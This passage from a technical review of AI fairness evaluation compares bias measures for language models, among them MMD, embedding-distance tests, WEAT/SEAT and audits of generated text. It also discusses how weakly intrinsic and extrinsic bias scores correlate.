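A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With this kernel, MMD is also zero only for identical distributions. If the kernel is the inner product, MMD compares only the average vectors, so it can't detect that one group's answers are more varied. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012) proved in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* that energy distance is twice the squared MMD for a suitable kernel, so choosing between the two measures amounts to choosing a kernel.

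Suppose a model advises John to become an engineer in half its answers and a teacher in the other half, but always advises Amy to become a teacher. Engineering answers have the vector (1, 0) and teaching answers have (0, 1), so an engineering answer and a teaching answer are √2 apart. The table gives the long-run averages, with σ = 1 for the Gaussian kernel.

| Measure | Two of John's answers | Two of Amy's answers | One of each | Result |
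|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy distance (average distance) | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Squared MMD (average kernel) | 0.68 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| JSD, John's prompt as the original (share that match) | 0.5 | not used | 0.5 | 0 |
| JSD, Amy's prompt as the original (share that match) | not used | 1 | 0.5 | 0.22 |

Energy distance and MMD both detect that Amy never gets engineering advice. Distribution-based perturbation analysis misses this when John's prompt is the original. Half of the pairs of John's answers match, and so do half of the pairs that combine one of his answers with one of Amy's, so P₀ and P₁ have the same distribution. The method never compares the new answers, in this case Amy's, with each other. Researchers who use it should run it in both directions, or use energy distance or MMD with the same reshuffling of answers.

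MMD has other uses with language models. *MMD-Flagger* (2025) applies it to sampled answers to detect hallucinations, and *AgentProv* (2026) uses it to audit companies that host models.

### Gender cues in essay feedback

In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025) used an embedding test to look for gender bias. Six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, generated feedback on 600 real student essays. In one experiment, Du and colleagues swapped the gendered words in the essays, such as "he" and "she". In another, they left the essays unchanged and told the model that the author was John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school or Alex at a mixed school. They measured the average cosine distance between the two groups of feedback and compared it with the distance after reshuffling the feedback between the groups.

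Changing male words to female ones produced a significant shift in all six models, with effect sizes from 0.26 to 0.29, but changing female words to male ones produced no significant shift in any of them. The author's identity had a significant effect in three models, with effect sizes for John and Emily of 0.20 in GPT-5 mini, 0.62 in GPT-4o mini and 1.19 in Llama 3 8B.

As a control, Du and colleagues submitted 300 essays a second time without changes. The distance differed from the reshuffled value by at most 0.0003, compared with 0.0075 to 0.0107 when they replaced male words. Random variation between answers therefore can't explain the main result. But three of the six control results had p-values below 0.05, so this test can flag differences of no practical importance.

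The feedback may have shifted only because it repeated words from the essay. The swap changed "Seagoing Cowboys" to "Seagoing Cowgirls" in one essay, and GPT-4o mini then praised the student's passion for the Seagoing Cowgirls. The embedding of that feedback would change even if the advice were identical. If essays about cowboys were more common among those with male words, this repetition could also explain why only one direction of the swap had an effect. Du and colleagues argue that their test allows for quoted text because it reshuffles feedback from all the essays. Reshuffling accounts for words that happen to vary between essays, but not for words the researchers changed throughout one group.

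The identity experiment has a similar problem, because a model that begins its feedback with "Emily" or "John" will produce two distinct groups of vectors. In the three models with a significant effect, feedback for Alex also differed from feedback for both John and Emily, as we would expect if the names caused much of the shift.

A distance also doesn't show whether Amy's answers are more helpful than John's, less helpful or just different. *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025) therefore combines cosine distance with a language model's rating of each answer's quality. Some differences are desirable. One of the sample answers about heart disease mentions that risk can vary between ethnic groups, so a different answer after changing a patient's ethnicity might reflect sound medical advice.

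### When the embedding model is biased or blind

The embedding model is also a language model, so it can have the same stereotyped associations as the model under test. If it places "she" close to "nurse", changing "he" to "she" may shift the embedding of an answer about nursing less than that of an answer about engineering, even though the advice doesn't change in either answer.

A biased embedding model can't cause false positives when the two prompts produce the same distribution of answers, because the permutation test is valid for any embedding. But if the answers differ at all, even by one pronoun, the embedding model can exaggerate a harmless difference or hide a harmful one. An answer that advises John to ask for a salary of $90,000 and one that advises Amy to ask for $80,000 may have almost identical vectors, because nearly all their words are the same.

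Rauba and colleagues assume that embedding distances match human judgements of similarity. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often the two match in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*. People read 383 sets of three long answers and decided which of two answers was closer in meaning to the third, or whether they were equally close. Four methods based on modern embeddings matched people's judgements 69 to 77 per cent of the time.

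Their own method, FiSCo, agreed 80 per cent of the time. It uses a language model to break each answer into claims and check whether the other answer supports them. The similarity of two answers is the share of their claims that are supported. In the salary example, the two figures would be conflicting claims, so FiSCo could detect a difference that an embedding might miss. However, the language model that checks the claims could be biased itself.

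FiSCo then uses a t-test to compare similarities within groups with similarities between groups. The t-test treats these similarities as independent, but this has a different effect from reshuffling similarities in the 2024 preprint. FiSCo uses the similarities within both groups, so an unusual answer lowers the within-group and between-group averages equally and doesn't change the gap between them. The t-test still counts this variation as noise, so it is more likely to miss a real difference.

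Among the older models that Xu and colleagues tested, the share of prompts with a significant racial difference ranged from 10 per cent in three models, including GPT-3.5, to 37 per cent in Mistral 7B. Claude 3 Sonnet had significant gender differences in 5 per cent of prompts, about what chance would produce at the 0.05 level.

### Checking a significant shift

To measure how much the answers shift for reasons unrelated to a social group, a researcher can make control changes, such as rewording the question or replacing John with Paul as well as with Amy. In the 2024 preprint, rewording alone caused a significant shift 15 per cent of the time in GPT-4 and 45 per cent in the least stable model, although the invalid reshuffling may have inflated these figures. The evidence for gender bias is strong only if swapping names across genders consistently shifts the answers more than swapping names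 within each gender. As in audits of decisions, testing this requires many names.

If changing the name has no significant effect, the researcher also needs to test a change that should affect the answers, such as a different cholesterol level for the patient. If the test can't detect that change with the same number of answers, it has too little power to show that names don't matter.

A researcher can remove the effect of repeated words by masking names, pronouns and other gendered words in every answer before embedding it. "Emily should revise her introduction" and "John should revise his introduction" both become "[NAME] should revise [PRONOUN] introduction". If the shift disappears, the masked words probably caused it. If it remains, the researcher still has to look for clues that the masking missed, such as "waitress" or "all-girls school".

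A second embedding model can show whether the result depends on the first, as it did for the medical roles. Researchers should choose both models in advance and report both results. Agreement is only partial reassurance, because embedding models trained on similar text may have the same biases. When answers fall into clear categories, researchers can avoid embeddings. *AgentProv* uses a kernel that is 1 when a model chooses the same option for the same prompt and 0 otherwise. The same kernel would work for career advice if researchers first sorted the answers by recommended job.

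Finally, people have to read the answers to find out what changed and whether it could harm anyone. Du and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini gave boys more suggestions, such as "You could have used", and girls more instructions, such as "Focus on the errors I mentioned". But they chose excerpts from clearly separated clusters, which makes the differences look more typical than they are. On their measure of language that supports a student's independence, feedback scored 28.0 for boys, 27.1 for girls and 25.5 for students with no stated gender. Boys' and girls' scores were closer to each other than to the score for students with no stated gender, so these results are weak evidence that girls got worse feedback. A fairer check would have people rate a random sample of masked answers without knowing which prompt produced each one.

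## Whether the measures agree and predict unfair behaviour

Bias tests on vectors or word probabilities are quick, while an audit of a system's decisions or writing can take thousands of prompts. If the quick tests predicted audit results, researchers could often skip the audits. Several studies have tested whether they do by correlating the scores.

These studies calculate the correlation over different things. Some alter one set of vectors many times and check whether an application becomes fairer as the vectors' WEAT score falls. Others compare different models, which is the useful comparison for someone choosing between them. Still others compare occupations within one model, to see whether those with the strongest gender associations also have the most unequal results. A measure can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, it can predict which models behave unfairly even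 if lowering a model's score doesn't make that model fairer.

### Altering word vectors

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether less biased word vectors make applications fairer. They knew of no earlier study that had done so. They trained vectors with word2vec and with fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from pieces of its spelling. They then used the vectors in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to, in sentences like "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", and in systems that detect hate speech in English or Spanish tweets.

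The researchers changed the amount of bias in two ways. First, they altered the training text. Removing sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" lowers the bias, and removing sentences that contradict the stereotype raises it. Second, they altered the finished vectors, for example by moving "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst", or the reverse. After each change, they recalculated WEAT, trained the application and measured the gaps between groups in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases it finds).

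This gave 32 combinations of application, WEAT word lists, embedding method and gap:

| Application | Bias | Correlation with WEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, English | Gender | Moderate and positive with word2vec, none with fastText |
| Hate speech, English | Gender | None overall |
| Hate speech, Spanish | Gender | Never positive; moderate and negative for precision with fastText |
| Hate speech, Spanish | Migrants | None overall, with a few positive and negative correlations in particular set-ups |

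The pronoun sentences and the WEAT lists both use common career words, which probably explains why the correlation is clearest there. In English hate speech, the recall gap grew as WEAT scores rose when the researchers altered the vectors, but shrank as WEAT scores rose when they altered the training text. A developer therefore couldn't predict from a WEAT score alone which way the gap would move. The Spanish results are weaker evidence because they come from fewer data points with a narrower range of WEAT scores.

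Both methods used word lists that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had expanded from WEAT's own. The changes therefore affected the words that WEAT measures, while the applications may have relied on other words. This is a good reason not to judge a debiasing method by its WEAT score, but it doesn't show whether WEAT can rank unaltered vectors.

### Comparing BERT, GPT-2 and their relatives

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared 19 unaltered models in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*. The intrinsic measures were CEAT, the blank-filling score and StereoSet. The extrinsic measures were false alarms by toxicity detectors built on the models, and the toxicity, sentiment and stereotypes in text the models wrote. For each measure, they calculated how much a model's scores varied between groups, such as Asian, Black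 and White people, then correlated these variances across models.

The 24 correlations of CEAT and the blank-filling score with toxicity and sentiment ranged from −0.58 to 0.73 and averaged 0.01. StereoSet's five correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.10, even though StereoSet was part of the training data for the classifier that detected stereotypes in the written text. The correlations with written text come from 12 of the 19 models, because the other seven were unsuitable for writing text. With 12 models, a correlation has to reach about ±0.58 to be significant.

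Cao and colleagues then tried to make the measures more alike. When they replaced CEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words with toxic and non-toxic ones, its average correlation with the toxicity measures rose from 0.11 to 0.39, and the correlation for gender and written text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. Matching the ethnic groups in StereoSet to those in the written text raised one correlation from −0.08 to 0.19, and using StereoSet's own sentences as prompts raised another from −0.18 to 0.02. With 12 models, changes as small as these two could easily be due to chance.

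Intrinsic measures also disagree with one another. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) drew 20 random sets of professions and found that many SEAT templates ranked the sets by bias in different orders. "There is the …" and "The … is there" use the same words, but their scores had a slight negative correlation. The templates agreed better when the researchers used the vector of the inserted word instead of the whole sentence. Part of the disagreement may come from the design, since random sets from one list of professions probably have similar amounts of bias, so the differences between their scores would be mostly noise.

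Delobelle and colleagues also compared five models on BiasInBios, a test of how well a system recognises men's and women's occupations from their biographies. Most intrinsic measures correlated negatively with it. They say this is expected because BiasInBios gives higher scores for more bias, but two measures that both rise with bias should correlate positively. With only five models, a correlation also has to reach ±0.88 to be significant. The results are therefore too weak to support either the advice in the paper's abstract to avoid embedding-based measures or the recommendation in its conclusion of one such measure, Tan and Celis's word-level test. The paper's other advice, to test the application itself, doesn't depend on these correlations.

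### Before and after fine-tuning

Developers usually adapted models like BERT by fine-tuning, which means training them further on examples of one task. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether a model's earlier biases survive fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise 28 occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed, and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia.

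The intrinsic and extrinsic scores correlated at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across 50 terms for social groups. Removing the gender component from RoBERTa's vectors lowered the intrinsic blank-filling score, but the fine-tuned system was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon's occupation as a female surgeon's. Even a model that started with random weights, and so had no earlier associations, showed nearly the same pattern of gender gaps after fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.93 across occupations).

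Steed and colleagues attribute the original correlation mainly to the same stereotypes appearing in both the general training text and the fine-tuning data. In their regression, a 10 per cent increase in women's share of an occupation's biographies was associated with a 6.5 per cent increase in the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates. A reduction in intrinsic bias as large as the one the correction produced for nurses was associated with an increase of only 0.5 per cent in that ratio.

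Women's share of the biographies in each occupation predicts the gaps, but balancing the numbers of men's and women's biographies hardly changed them either. Steed and colleagues point out that balancing doesn't change the wording around each occupation, so the fine-tuned model can still learn differences in how people describe male and female surgeons.

### Short tests and realistic use

Many people now adapt a model by prompting it, without changing its parameters. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) checked whether a short test predicts what a model writes for such prompts. The short test compares the probabilities of male and female next words after a phrase such as "accountant is". In the realistic tests, models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to be an accountant, profiles of imaginary users for product research, and paragraphs for people learning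 English. The researchers used 40 occupations and classified each text by its pronouns.

Let m and f be the male and female shares for an occupation, and let s and a be the shares that fit and contradict its stereotype. The three scores are averages over occupations:

$$\text{neutrality}=\operatorname{mean}|m-f|,\qquad\text{skew}=\operatorname{mean}(m-f),\qquad\text{stereotype}=\operatorname{mean}(s-a)$$

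Suppose a model makes 90 per cent of engineers and 30 per cent of nurses male. Its neutrality score is (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6, its skew is (0.8 − 0.4)/2 = 0.2 and its stereotype score is 0.6. If it made 90 per cent of each group male, its neutrality score and skew would each be 0.8 and its stereotype score would be 0.

The table gives the rank correlations between the short test and each realistic test, calculated over seven versions of Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM:

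| Realistic test | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the short test correctly identified the least biased model in three of nine cases, about what guessing would achieve. Among all seven models, it was wrong in all nine cases. Nine random guesses would all be wrong about a quarter of the time, so this doesn't show that the test is worse than guessing.

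With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about ±0.79 to be significant, and an observed correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.8. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80 per cent power would take about 29 models. The study is therefore too small to show that short tests are useless. Lum and colleagues conclude only that no evidence yet justifies using them as a proxy for bias in real use.

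This short test may also be unusually poor. People rarely write a gendered word straight after "accountant is", so the test compares words that are all improbable. The published list of female words also leaves out "she", although the male list includes "he". If the omission is more than a misprint, it would make the models look more male-biased. But averaging over ten templates did not improve the agreement in Llama 2.

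The realistic tests hardly predicted each other. Their rank correlations, averaged over the three scores and including GPT-4 and Mixtral, were 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18. These are also imprecise, but they give a developer who has tested a model's stories no reason to assume that its user profiles have similar biases.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have found closer agreement between intrinsic and extrinsic measures when the two have more in common. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) argues that earlier results conflict partly because researchers used unrelated measures for the two kinds of bias. It applies one measure to both, based on whether a model prefers a male or female pronoun for each occupation, and correlates the results across occupations. It finds that biases can carry over when a user adapts a model with a prompt. This is less surprising than transfer through fine-tuning,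 since a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters.

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes a similar split in the literature, with weak correlations in some fine-tuning studies and stronger ones for prompting and summarisation. In the summarisation study, which Lum and colleagues describe, researchers tested whether a model linked names with nationalities. They then put names such as "Naoki Tsukahara" into biographies of people from other countries and counted how often the summary gave the wrong nationality. Both measures test the same link between a name and a country, so we would expect them to agree more closely than WEAT and hate speech detection do.

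BiasLens, the method in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025), calculates bias from a model's internal representations of concepts. Its scores correlated with SEAT's effect sizes at 0.79 and 0.73 in two versions of Google's Gemma 2. They also correlated positively with every behavioural measure they were compared with. But the SEAT comparison included only occupations with a statistically significant bias, and leaving out weak cases usually raises a correlation because the remaining ones are further apart. The correlation is also across occupations rather than models, so it doesn't show that BiasLens can identify the fairer of two models.

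*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reaches the more negative conclusion stated in its title. It also notes that researchers increasingly treat bias as a family of context-dependent measurements.

Measures can be hard to compare even within one application. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) had 13 models act as judges and found that the models with more consistent decisions showed bias on more details of a case. This may be because consistent decisions contain less noise, so the same bias is more likely to be statistically significant. Counting significant biases would then make consistent models look more biased. Comparing the sizes of the biases would avoid this.

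### Why agreement is weak

The measures may disagree because they measure different things. CEAT's improvement with toxic words and the clearer correlation for pronouns and careers support this explanation. The low correlations between stories and user profiles also support it, since the occupations and scores were identical and only the kind of text changed. A large study would count against it if measures of the same association, for the same groups and in the same setting, still disagreed.

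Noise also weakens correlations. Psychologists call a measure reliable if repeating it gives similar results. If R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of two measures, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}\approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

Noise in two measures lowers the observed correlation between them. If their reliabilities are 0.4 and 0.9, a true correlation of 0.7 would appear as 0.42. The disagreement between SEAT's templates and the large effects of design choices in Husse and Spitz's comparison suggest that SEAT's reliability is low. Extrinsic measures can be noisy too. When Cao and colleagues raised GPT-2's temperature from 0.5 to 1, the share of negative sentences rose from 4.6 to 15.6 per cent. If noise is the main cause of the low correlations, averaging over more templates, word lists and training runs should raise them. It did not for the short test on Llama 2, although that check covered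 only ten templates. Noise also can't explain a consistent negative correlation, such as the one for recall in English hate speech.

Researchers can test whether mismatched word lists are a problem by giving both measures the same groups and words. Matching the groups for StereoSet had little effect, but the comparison covered only 12 models, too few to rule out a moderate improvement.

Fine-tuning can introduce its own biases and override earlier ones. The model that started from random numbers is strong evidence for this, since its gaps can't have come from general training. But fine-tuning doesn't fully explain why measures disagree. Lum and colleagues ran the short and realistic tests on the same models, without fine-tuning them in between, and still found little agreement.

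Hai and Li suggest another explanation, that intrinsic tests usually mention a group in every text, while few real texts do. This could explain why probes predict unfair behaviour poorly, since their near-perfect scores on such tests hardly differ between models. It doesn't explain the disagreement about pronouns or bedtime stories, because those texts contain gendered words too. Researchers could test the explanation by adding texts that mention no group to a benchmark and checking whether its scores predict unfair behaviour better.

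The best-supported of these explanations is that the measures disagree because they measure different things. Noise probably adds to the disagreement in most of the studies.

### Studying culture and training data

Word vectors can still be useful for studying the text they come from, even if their bias scores are only weakly linked to bias in applications. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that WEAT began as an indicator of human-like associations and that researchers only later used it to predict bias. They still recommend it for social science and for studying bias in human writing. Garg and colleagues, for example, used word vectors to trace American stereotypes through the twentieth century. Their claims are about books and newspapers, so the right checks are censuses, surveys and the texts themselves.

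Intrinsic measures can also help developers choose training data. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) applied WEAT's effect size to models that represent images and text in the same vector space. The training data predicted the bias. The bias scores also correlated with the models' success on standard tasks such as image classification, but this is not evidence that the scores predict unfair treatment.

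### Stating what a measure is for

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett et al., 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology. It found that 16 per cent gave only a vague motivation or none, and 32 per cent had no apparent ethical motivation, often because they were concerned with system performance. Thirty papers cited allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many papers on embeddings justified their work by citing hypothetical effects on tasks such as sorting résumés, but did not test for those effects.

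Researchers have used the term "racial bias" for very different problems. It has described African American names that lie close to unpleasant words in an embedding, sentiment scores that change with the name in a sentence, and software that rates African-American English as more offensive. The first two concern people mentioned in a text, while the third concerns the text's author.

Blodgett and colleagues recommend that researchers state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They also recommend treating representational harm as a problem in itself and working with the communities that a system affects. Stating the harm would clarify which correlations matter. A researcher who claims that biased vectors harm job applicants needs evidence about hiring decisions. If the objection is that a system demeans Muslims, the researcher needs evidence about the text its users read,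 and a weak correlation between the bias measure and hiring decisions would be irrelevant.

Psychology has a well-developed method for checking what a test measures. A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the quality that its users say they do, and researchers look for several kinds of evidence:

- **Agreement with other tests of the same quality.** Different SEAT templates often fail this check.
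- **No response to unrelated qualities.** The association test for chat models did poorly here, because it also produced associations for neutral verbs.
- **Prediction of relevant outcomes.** WEAT passed for pronouns with word2vec vectors and failed for hate speech.

In *Position*, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) argue that AI evaluation should borrow from psychological testing. They propose estimating how informative each test item is and choosing items to suit each model, instead of giving every model the same set. In bias tests, these estimates could identify flawed items like the CrowS-Pairs sentence about "the Canada". But the method infers underlying traits from a model's answers, and the low correlations between stories, profiles and exercises are a reason to doubt that gender bias is a single trait. If it isn't, one precise score could be an average of several unrelated tendencies.

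### The measures compared

The survey by Gallegos and colleagues groups measures by the data they use. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) instead separates the kind of bias from the access to the model that a researcher needs. On this view, a prompt can measure intrinsic bias if it brings out a model's general associations. Their method builds a network from the words that people or models freely associate, such as "cat" and "dog", and simulates how activation spreads from one word to others. Because the procedure is the same for people and models, it allows a direct comparison between them, which Bai and colleagues' test does not.

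Abramski and colleagues suggest that associations in a model's answers predict real-world bias better than its vectors do. They cite Bai and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4, but that experiment used deliberately similar tasks, so their claim remains uncertain.

The table summarises the main families of measures. Each claim applies only to the words, prompts and groups that the researcher tested.

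| Measures | Access needed | What they detect | What they miss | Claim a positive result supports | Claim a null result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association tests on vectors (WEAT, SEAT, CEAT) | Vectors | A difference between two target lists in their closeness to two attribute lists | Bias that both target lists share | The vectors associate the two lists differently | This test did not find a difference |
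| Projections and distances (Direct Bias, RIPA, SAME) | Vectors | Words that lean towards one group | Associations outside the chosen direction, such as clusters of stereotyped jobs | These words lean towards a group in the vectors | Little lean in that direction, though other traces may remain |
| Co-occurrence counts (PMI) | The text itself | Words that appear unusually often near words for a group | Links through synonyms, and whom the words describe | The text directly associates the word with the group | Little direct association, if the confidence interval is narrow |
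| Probes | Hidden states | Information about a group or stereotype | Whether the model uses the information, and whether that is unfair | The layer encodes the information, if control tests rule out memorising | Any separation is below a chosen size, if the test had enough power |
| Word and sentence probabilities (blank-filling, CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet) | Probabilities | A preference for stereotyped wording | Effects on decisions, and opposite preferences that cancel | The model gives stereotyped wording a higher probability | No overall preference was found in these sentences |
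| Audits of decisions and scores | Answers | Unequal treatment of otherwise identical cases | Bias in other tasks or prompts, and opposite effects that cancel | The group changed the model's decisions in this task | The average gap is below a chosen margin, if an equivalence test confirms it |
| Word association tests for chat models | Answers | Associations that appear when the model has to choose | What the model does without a forced choice | The model produces the association when prompted | Very little, especially if the model recognised the test |
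| Embedding distance between answers | Answers and a separate embedding model | A shift in content or wording | Whether the shift is harmful, and small details such as a salary | The answers changed with the group | Any shift is probably smaller than a control change that the same test detected |
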